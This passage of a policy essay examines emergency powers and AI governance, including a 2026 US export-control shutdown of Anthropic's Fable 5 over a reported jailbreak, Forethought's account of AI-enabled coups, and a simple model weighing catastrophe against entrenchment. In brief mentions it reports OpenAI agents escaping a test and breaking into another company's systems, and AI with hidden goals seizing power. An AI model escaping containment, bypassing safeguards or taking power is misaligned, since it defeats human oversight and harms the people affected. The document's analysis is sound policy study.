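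These deaths do not clearly count against limits on power. US governors could already close schools and businesses in early March 2020, and the British government imposed its lockdown under a public health law from 1984. Leaders in both countries had the authority they needed and hesitated to use it. More emergency power would have made little difference, but better information or earlier pressure from parliament and the press might have helped.

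In Hungary, by contrast, parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date on March 30, 2020, and made some reporting about Covid-19 punishable by up to five years in prison, according to V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*. Parliament ended that arrangement in June, but Orbán went on governing by decree. His government declared a new Covid-19 emergency in November, and in May 2022, as that one was about to run out, it declared another because of the war in Ukraine.

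### What the powers that ended had in common

Most of the emergency powers that ended did so because someone other than their holder could end them. Indian voters removed Gandhi, and Pennsylvania's legislature bypassed its governor by taking the matter to voters. The German Reichstag could legally cancel Hindenburg's decrees, but it could not form a majority that would survive another dissolution. Peltz finds that an independent high court and oversight by the opposition make abuse less likely, and that the wording of the emergency provisions can also reduce the risk.

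Who bore the burden also mattered. Lockdowns affected nearly everyone, including legislators' friends and donors. Sanctions mostly affect foreigners, who can't vote, and French house arrest affected a few hundred people whose confinement most voters supported. This is perhaps why American legislatures acted on Covid-19 emergency powers within about a year, while Congress has left the Iran emergency in place for decades.

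Emergency powers lasted longer when the danger had no recognizable end. A war or pandemic ends, but no government can announce that terrorism is over. Even when the original danger disappeared, as the threat of a German atomic bomb did, a large organization could continue if it had a new enemy. These patterns come from a handful of cases, and a different selection might suggest others.

None of this research concerns AI, but the patterns can be applied to it. The halt treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted has most of the features of powers that last. Its heaviest restrictions would fall on a small group of researchers and chip owners, the danger has no obvious end, and repeal would be difficult, as the drafters intend. A power to license releases would also directly burden only a few companies, but they are rich and have lobbyists in Washington, so they would be much better able to fight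 it than a suspect confined to a French town.

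## What happened when the US government treated AI models as a security emergency?

In 2026 the United States developed something close to a licensing system for releasing advanced AI models, though Congress passed no law to create one. Officials relied on government purchasing and export laws, an executive order that expressly ruled out licensing, and private requests to companies.

### The Pentagon's blacklist

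The year's first dispute was about how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. The Defense Department wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department declared the company a "supply chain risk". Formal letters dated March 3 followed. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received that label before.

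The Pentagon issued two designations under different statutes, so Anthropic was fighting in two courts, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked one of them. Lin rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, as quoted in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*. Two weeks later the appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend the other designation but agreed that the case needed a speedy decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

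The dispute began over contract terms, not over what the public might do with Claude. But when officials said in June that Anthropic's newest models were too dangerous to leave on the market, the dispute gave people a reason to doubt the government's motives.

### An order that ruled out licensing

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that small banks' worries about cyberattacks drew in Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. An early plan would have given the government 90 days to test new models before release. According to the R Street Institute, Trump dropped it after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies down relative to China.

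Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a "voluntary framework" under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials. The order stated that it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

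The administration conceded little by that denial because, as an essay in Just Security observed, it could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing statute or a new law from Congress, and the order invoked no such statute. The Commerce Department did use an existing statute ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The letter of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defending computer systems.

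Within days, officials came to believe that Fable 5's safeguards had a serious weakness. Politico, quoted by Understanding AI, described a "frantic 24-hour effort" to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the safeguards in a call on Friday, June 12. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. By midnight, Anthropic had switched both off worldwide.

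Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which officials normally send to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes rules on which items, destinations and uses need a licence. One of these rules covers exports that might help military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Exporters can't always tell where their products will end up, so the rule lets BIS inform a company that a particular export carries an unacceptable risk of reaching such an agency. The company then needs a licence for that export.

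BIS does not have to consult the public first because, at least on paper, it is only applying an existing rule to one company and one product. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that they do not have to formally approve an "is informed" letter, S&P Global (2026) reported. The letters are also private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, and that public restrictions often follow.

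Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was far broader, since it applied to every foreign person in every country. It remained secret until Bloomberg published it on June 16. It cited the rule on military intelligence and a section of the 2018 act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies. On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public notice process in that section, and what evidence he had of a military-intelligence use.

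### Why a ban on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

Americans could legally have kept using both models. But under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. The restriction also covered a French tourist in Chicago and any Anthropic engineer in San Francisco who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident.

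Anthropic did not know which of its customers were foreign, because people signed up with an email address and were not asked their nationality. The letter took effect at once, and Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Continuing to serve any foreign user could have been a violation. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called the practical result a "global kill switch". He also warned that controls on a model can keep a company's foreign researchers from working on the problem that worries the government. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees two weeks later.

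### Was it legal?

Commerce had to treat using a model over the internet as an export for the first time. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends questions and gets answers but never receives the model. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that most members thought existing law did not cover it.

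Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might reply that access to a model may give away some of its technology, because a rival can train a new model on its answers to a huge number of questions, a process called distillation. The essay argues against this. Under the export rules, a company may show foreigners in the United States the machine-readable form of a program without making a deemed export, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from it to the original code. If that possibility does not count as a release of technology, the possibility of distillation probably should not either.

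Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and thought the government had at least a plausible case, because answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology. But the letter named the two models, not any particular kind of answer. On June 23 a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and Commerce withdrew it a week later.

### How serious was the weakness?

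David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. In remarks quoted by Rozenshtein, he said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, meaning a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the jailbreak was enough to make a cyber weapon work, Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the government turned to export controls reluctantly, as a last resort. Kessler later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

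Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening. It wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the technique to be essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. According to the company, this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other models on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any jailbreak.

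On June 30 Anthropic gave a longer account, disclosing that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Its first statement had not mentioned this. The company tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

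The evidence about what this jailbreak exposed favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company's own tests. The government published no tests. Kessler attributed the assessment of models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

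The government had a better argument about what the jailbreak might lead to. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, and Anthropic had warned that someone would probably eventually find a "universal" jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of them. An official who learned that the safeguards had failed once could not know at first how far the failure went. This is also a partial answer to the complaint that GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, because GPT-5.5 was less capable and a worse failure of its safeguards would have exposed less.

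### Eighteen days later

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than a hundred approved American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable 5, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1.

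Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, and computing power for the government's own research. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and that Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved American organizations.

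It is hard to tell how freely Anthropic agreed to this. The company had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and it had restricted Mythos to selected partners before anyone ordered it to. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have ruined the sale.

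### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6, would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had asked for this, and OpenAI agreed without a formal order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began his announcement with "Bad news". In a statement quoted by the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". In early July the administration approved a general release.

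The delay weakened the suspicion that the government was only persecuting Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treated the delay as the answer to whether Anthropic was a special case or the first company to come under a new policy. The two companies fared differently, but one had complied with an official request and the other had refused. This difference is some defence against the charge of favouritism, but it also shows that the requests were not really voluntary. Kessler said as much at the July hearing. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

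The voluntary framework was supposed to turn all this into a regular procedure. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking to see it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the big AI companies had already read the rules, while developers of open-source models had largely been left out. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and that it was unclear which models it covered or whether participating companies could share their models with foreign governments.

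In an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner described what could go wrong. With no public rules, an administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival company in which his family had invested. Conner offers these as hypotheticals and has no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if one did.

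### An exceptional measure without an emergency

Trump never declared a national emergency over AI. He might have tried to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most current US national emergencies, but according to the Harvard Law Review essay, it would have been an even weaker basis. The act bars the president from restricting "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The export statute has no such ban, so on this point ordinary law left the government freer than emergency law would have. Unlike a declared emergency, Lutnick's letter could also be secret and needed no yearly renewal.

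A count of declared emergencies would leave out this episode, as it would France after 2017, and a critic who listened only for speeches about survival would also have missed it. Lutnick acted without first persuading any audience, and Sacks explained the action publicly only afterwards. This is closer to the Paris School's view of security as something officials do in the course of their work than to Wæver's view of it as a claim made by a leader.

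The danger was also different from the one in the urgency argument. Officials feared that someone would use Fable 5 to attack computer systems, not that the model would kill everyone. The government acted within days, kept its reasons secret and was hardest on the company it was already fighting. This is good evidence of how a government behaves when it treats AI as a security matter. It is weaker evidence about the effects of warning people of extinction, because such warnings did not prompt the government to act.

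### What the courts decided

Judges had more time to examine the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, and they disagreed about it. On August 27 Lin ruled that the designation before her was unlawful. She wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics, and noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger. That makes it unlikely that the government really feared sabotage.

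Four weeks later the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, with one judge dissenting. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. The industry group CCIA objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

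The courts were of some help to Anthropic, which got its first favourable ruling about three weeks after the March letters. But the government had two statutes to rely on, so it could lose under one and still keep its label under the other. Anthropic got Fable 5 back on the market by negotiating with the officials who had removed it.

### Leicht on why something sticks

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks the government will keep treating AI as a security issue despite objections, and that this is partly justified. He argues that models that can carry out cyberattacks, and perhaps soon help design new diseases, threaten the state's monopoly on violence, which no government will tolerate for long. But he objects that each step makes the next one easier. Officials overreach, protests force them into a partial retreat, and "something usually sticks".

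Leicht thinks the executive order will work this way even if nobody uses it to ban anything. Once the NSA sees every new model first, its officials can delay a release by slowing down a test or returning a call on Monday instead of Friday. Much of the information will be secret, so the intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to decide. The government could even use the most advanced AI to monitor chips and hold back rival developers. Leicht considers such control feasible because AI companies, unlike fifteenth-century printers, depend on huge data centres and the government's goodwill.

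The summer's events fit this account fairly well. The government gave up its order against Anthropic but kept a say in who may use Mythos 5, and OpenAI waited for permission though it had received no order. Higgs expected governments to return most of the powers they take in a crisis, so his version of the ratchet allows for a retreat within three weeks, which a simpler version in which powers only grow would not. Six months is too short to know how much of the power the government kept will last.

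Leicht may be too fatalistic, though. He plays down the industry's campaign against the first draft of the executive order, which cut the review period from 90 days to 30. The withdrawal of Fable 5 also ended quickly, perhaps because so many people noticed. Anthropic says the model had reached hundreds of millions of people, including customers of a rich company with allies in Congress. Leicht's own proposals, such as giving outside evaluators a larger role and passing a modest law soon, depend on pressure making some difference.

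### Frazier on emergencies that have not happened

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) warned that fears of catastrophic or existential risk from AI "threaten to normalize" emergency powers before any emergency occurs. He was concerned about both state and federal officials.

The June shutdown supports Frazier's point about timing, because the government acted on what Fable 5 might do when nobody had reported an attack that used it. It supports his point about emergency powers less directly, because Lutnick did not use any. If anything, Frazier's phrase is too narrow, since a legislature could strictly limit emergency powers and leave the export statute unchanged.

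Planners would object that they want governments to act "before any actual emergency" because, if a mistake with advanced AI cannot be corrected, acting once the emergency arrives is too late. That argument does not apply easily to Fable 5, whose safeguards Anthropic repaired in about two weeks. But the security concern behind the order had substance, as events showed in July, when OpenAI's own agents got out of a test and broke into another company's systems.

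### Amodei's proposal

Others think the government should have the power it used in June, but under proper rules. Amodei had argued for this in an essay published days before the letter arrived. He wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that presents unacceptable risks, based on a third-party assessment. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic also called for a statutory process that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

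Rozenshtein agrees that Congress should set standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Conner does too, though he distrusts this administration. He accepts that its action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate, and would let presidents restrict a model temporarily if they disclosed their reasons and courts could review the decision. Two bills in Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, begin to address some of this.

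Amodei's critics can point out that he asked for a power and then saw how a government might use it. The R Street Institute expects the export order to be a "standing policy tool" from now on for any president who finds a company inconvenient. Licensing may also help large developers, because they can afford the staff to deal with regulators and small rivals can't. Kessler, arguing from the other side, told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A slow procedure would indeed be dangerous if someone found a universal jailbreak.

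The hardest part of Amodei's proposal is deciding what the third party's assessment has to prove. In June the third party was Amazon, which had a strong financial interest in Anthropic's success, yet its report led to an order that many experts thought unjustified. There was no agreed way to judge how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how hard it is to discover. By Anthropic's tests, the June jailbreak would score low on the first measure, since much weaker models could do the same work. Officials have not published a scale of their own, though they might reasonably not want to rely on one written by the companies.

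## Is AI different enough from past emergencies to defeat the comparison?

Planners' best answer to the history of emergency powers is that societies in Germany, India and France survived their mistakes, whereas extinction allows no recovery. People can at least outlive a bad government, the argument goes, so if the world has to risk one or the other, it should risk the bad government. The premise about outliving governments is reconstructed from what the argument needs, not taken from a particular planner's writing. Without it, planners would have to count lasting tyranny as a loss on something like the scale of extinction.

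### Surviving mistakes

The historical record contains only mistakes that humanity survived, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites President John F. Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. If Kennedy was right, the world got through 1962 partly by luck, and trial and error deserves less credit than survivors give it. But the crisis is hardly evidence that central control is safer. Only governments held the weapons in 1962, and they did not fully control them. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval.

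Extinction is final by definition, but planners also have to show that a serious AI failure would cause extinction rather than a more familiar kind of disaster. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, draws on the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters. By its account, people had already delayed the fatal test or launch three times and found it awkward to delay again. It argues that an international AI project would probably behave the same way after three failed safety tests, except that the fourth attempt would kill everyone. This argument supports a halt treaty, but it counts against a single project as much as against a private company.

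Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the path to extinction into four steps: an initial failure, its spread, failed attempts to stop it, and survivors' failure to recover. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. The escape of OpenAI's agents, for example, is good evidence that developers can fail to contain AI systems, but not that survivors would be unable to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe an outcome in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but permanently lose any real influence over the future. They are writing about AI, but a human ruler equipped with AI could do the same to everyone else.

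Higher stakes also don't change the behaviour Higgs described. An agency that looks for new work when its first task ends will do so whether that task was closing banks or preventing extinction. Its officials may even find it easier to keep their powers, since few legislators would want to vote for a small chance of everyone dying. If the planners are right about the danger, their plan may be worth carrying out even if the agency outlasts its task, but they still have to count that as a drawback.

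### Outliving a bad government

Nazi rule lasted twelve years and the Soviet Union about seventy. Millions of people died under each, but the countries survived. Bad governments have ended because their rulers died, foreign armies defeated them, or the people carrying out their orders stopped obeying. In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, and an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building where their opponents had gathered. The coup collapsed within three days.

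Even a dictator today depends on soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research nonprofit Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this last check, because AI systems that did all this work could be loyal to one person.

This could happen in several ways. A head of state, who is often commander-in-chief, could press for military robots that obey him. Developers might train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority. Or the head of an AI company could secretly instruct its systems to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to weapons bought by the armed forces. A few people might also keep exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone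 else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. They would not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

Once in power, such a ruler would have little to fear from a strike, because AI would be doing the work. He could use it to replace even his closest allies. His death might not help, because he could leave AI systems pursuing his goals. Foreign armies might not help either, if rapid progress in AI had given his country a decisive lead.

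Forethought also argues that governments normally take care before they give weapons or public offices to machines, but that war, a pandemic or political unrest could lead them to deploy AI quickly under emergency powers, with little oversight. The AI would then replace people who might later have helped to end the emergency measures.

All this is a forecast, and nobody has staged such a coup. It would require AI that surpasses the best human experts in several fields and, for the military version, robots that can replace soldiers. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that both were well beyond the systems of the day, and that researchers could still easily detect the kinds of deception they had trained into models. It noted broad disagreement about when AI would surpass human experts, though many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. Others besides critics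 of central plans share the basic worry. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) predicts that AI will soon make repression possible on an unprecedented scale, and gives this as a reason for America to stay ahead of China.

Rozenshtein's October 2025 lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, makes a related argument that requires much less capable technology. American presidents have never fully controlled the executive branch because one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees. Civil servants delay orders, misread them or do not know what the president wants. A government could train an AI model on a president's speeches and orders and use it to check every memo in every agency. The president would then in effect have an opinion on wetland permits and organic labels without having thought about them.

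The federal government has taken a small step in this direction. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. Rozenshtein points out that a model could also look for signs of disloyalty. He thinks the slowness and independence of the bureaucracy may help protect Americans from tyranny.

AI would also strengthen the presidency by making it possible to enforce the law more fully. Prosecutors now ignore many minor offences because they lack time, but an automated system could pursue every visa overstay or unpaid tax bill. Congress set harsh penalties assuming that prosecutors would use them selectively, so full enforcement would punish people more severely than Congress intended.

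Rozenshtein makes a good case that AI will make presidents more powerful, but a powerful president can still lose an election. Entrenchment, meaning a concentration of authority that those subject to it can no longer reverse, would require something closer to the loyal armies Forethought describes. New kinds of refusal may also appear, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may be an early example, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* says there is no predictable balance yet between AI companies and the state.

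### The two dangers depend on the same fact

A ruler could make his power permanent only if his AI systems reliably obeyed him, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to being able to ensure this. If they are right, a dictator who replaced his army with a superintelligence would soon lose power to it, causing the catastrophe that planners fear rather than a lasting tyranny. But if people can steer such systems, extinction becomes less likely and permanent dictatorship becomes more likely.

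Forethought suggests that a coup using AI with hidden goals might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* adds that a coup would make such a takeover easier, because the coup's leader would have to trust the AI and could not easily have other people monitor it.

Entrenchment through AI is a strong objection to a single project, whose supporters believe that people can control the AI they build. It is a weaker objection to a halt treaty. Two governments that kept a ban on superintelligence could not use such a system to rule forever, although they would still have the tools Rozenshtein describes. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would unacceptably raise the risk of "permanent global tyranny". It is less clear what would make that tyranny permanent without very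 advanced AI. Its reach may be part of the answer, since a worldwide authority would have no foreign enemies to defeat it and its opponents would have nowhere to flee.

### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) compares one American-led effort with several competing ones. The first argument for merging them is that companies that fear their competitors may neglect safety, and a merged project would have no Western competitors. It could also pool all their chips and build a longer lead over China, which would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage, as AI passes from human level to superintelligence. Spies would have fewer targets, and the government could give the project its best protection.

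Forethought has doubts about each of these benefits. Regulation could reduce racing between companies without a merger, and competition sometimes improves safety, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and want to seem responsible. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. American leaders who had created the project to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause. Even the security advantage is uncertain, since a very large project would attract more determined spies and might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined.

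The effect on power is easier to predict, though not its size. A single project would have no competitor with the knowledge to expose its abuses and less reason to sell its best AI to the public. It would also be closer to the government, if only because the president would have just one project to deal with. Its founders could write in safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But a monopoly could later drop such a policy, because it wouldn't need to share its products to compete for customers.

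Forethought concludes that centralization is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but stresses its uncertainty. It puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI at under 10 per cent and says it has not modelled the trade-off between that danger and entrenchment. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept all of Forethought's reasoning about power and still want a single project if they thought it would make AI safer.

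They also reject the claim that centralization is coming anyway. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but if advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two. Forethought has since looked more favourably on a different kind of central project. A note in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) tentatively finds that a project run jointly by several governments would be feasible and desirable, though most of the series is unfinished and its authors do not plan to continue it.

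### A plan that tries to spread power

Some planners take entrenchment as seriously as their critics do. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, AI 2027, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group's *AI 2040* proposes an alternative, Plan A, in which the United States and China would agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and use the time to make it safe and spread its benefits, while keeping the arrangement reversible.

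*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the proposal against the charge of tyranny. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, much as American makers and sellers of Xanax do now. Either government could eventually halt the chips remotely. Companies would have to publish the research behind their models so that others could catch up. The group predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. The essay argues that without a plan, one company will probably win the race and then either share its power with the most ruthless parts of its own government or fight the government for it.

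Plan A would ban new open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, and would offset this by making companies share their research. The essay also concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without the sharing, which is an important weakness. One of Plan A's authors makes a similar concession in a discussion titled *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, but asks whether every other plan has the same problem.

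It does affect every plan that gives governments the power to shut off the world's AI chips. Muddling through has the advantage of not creating that power, but it might leave a company or an ambitious president with something similar. If Leicht is right that state control of AI could be stable, it matters a great deal who holds that power when politics turns bad.

### An emergency with no first or last day

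Hollande declared his emergency on the night of the Paris attacks, and Roosevelt closed the banks during a panic. Supporters of the urgency argument want governments to act before the disaster, based on a forecast. Seeing a danger coming gives governments time to draft careful rules. Supporters of Plan A do not expect governments to adopt it before 2028 or 2029, and until then they want only low-risk, reversible steps.

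But an anticipated emergency is hard to end, because a successful plan and a false alarm would look the same. If governments ban superintelligence and twenty years pass without a catastrophe, supporters will say the ban worked, opponents will say the danger was imaginary, and neither side will be able to prove it.

Rozenshtein argues that American emergency powers stayed within bounds largely because emergencies were rare and ended. AI could change this by giving foreign attackers a constant supply of new methods. In his example, a cyberattack on the power grid ends in 48 hours, but the surveillance the president ordered in response continues. He overstates how reliably past emergencies ended, since the one over Iran has continued since 1979, so AI would worsen a problem that Congress already has.

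Finke looked for a better way to end restrictions in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate. These treaties have rules for a member leaving early, but none specifies what would show that its work was done and the whole treaty could lapse. That omission hardly matters for biological weapons, because few people want them back. Under most proposals to limit AI, however, development is expected to resume one day, and Scher and colleagues gave their treaty unlimited duration.

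According to Finke, they have also suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions, including an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. None of these conditions is an event like a surrender or the last case of a disease. To establish a consensus, somebody would have to choose the experts and decide what to ask them, and governments might reject the answer. A count of accidents would be easier to check, but a decade without accidents under a ban would be little evidence of what would happen without one, and anyone who wanted to keep the ban could stage an accident.

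Technical tests have a similar problem. In one test Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Companies with billions at stake would also work hard to pass whatever test the treaty named, whether or not their systems had become safe. Finke considers the choice of test an open problem and would set up a new organization to propose one while the restrictions were in force.

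### A simple model

A small model helps show which beliefs decide between the possible catastrophe and the possible entrenchment compared so far. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any forecast.

Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe under ordinary politics, *r* the share of that chance that a plan removes, and *q* the chance that the plan causes entrenchment if no catastrophe happens. Let *v* be how bad entrenchment is compared with catastrophe, so *v* = 0.5 means half as bad.

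If catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, ordinary politics has an expected loss of *p*. The plan lowers the chance of catastrophe to *p*(1 − *r*), but in the remaining cases it adds a chance *q* of losing *v*. The plan is therefore better when

*rp* > *qv*(1 − *p*(1 − *r*)).

The left side is the danger the plan removes, and the right side is the danger it adds.

| | Effective plan | Weak plan |
|---|---|---|
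| Chance of catastrophe without the plan (*p*) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of it the plan removes (*r*) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Chance the plan causes entrenchment (*q*) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Badness of entrenchment (*v*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Danger removed | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Danger added | 0.045 | 0.084 |
| Better choice | The plan | Ordinary politics |

The two cases have the same chance of catastrophe and differ only in the quality of the plan. The effective plan would be worth adopting even if entrenchment were as bad as extinction, since it would then add a danger of 0.09. The weak plan would be worth adopting only if entrenchment were less than about a quarter as bad as extinction. Two people can therefore agree that AI has a one-in-five chance of causing catastrophe and still disagree about centralization if one of them trusts the government more.

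The model can also help weigh the benefit of deliberation against the risk of delay. Suppose that a rushed version of the effective plan has a 0.2 chance of causing entrenchment, and that six months of hearings and redrafting would bring this back to 0.1. The danger added by the plan would then fall by 0.045, from 0.09 to 0.045. But during those months the hazard that the plan could have removed would remain. If that hazard is 0.5 per cent a month, waiting adds about 0.03 to the danger, so deliberating is better. At 1 per cent a month it adds about 0.06, and adopting the rushed plan at once is better. On this rough arithmetic, the two options are equal at about 0.75 per cent a month.

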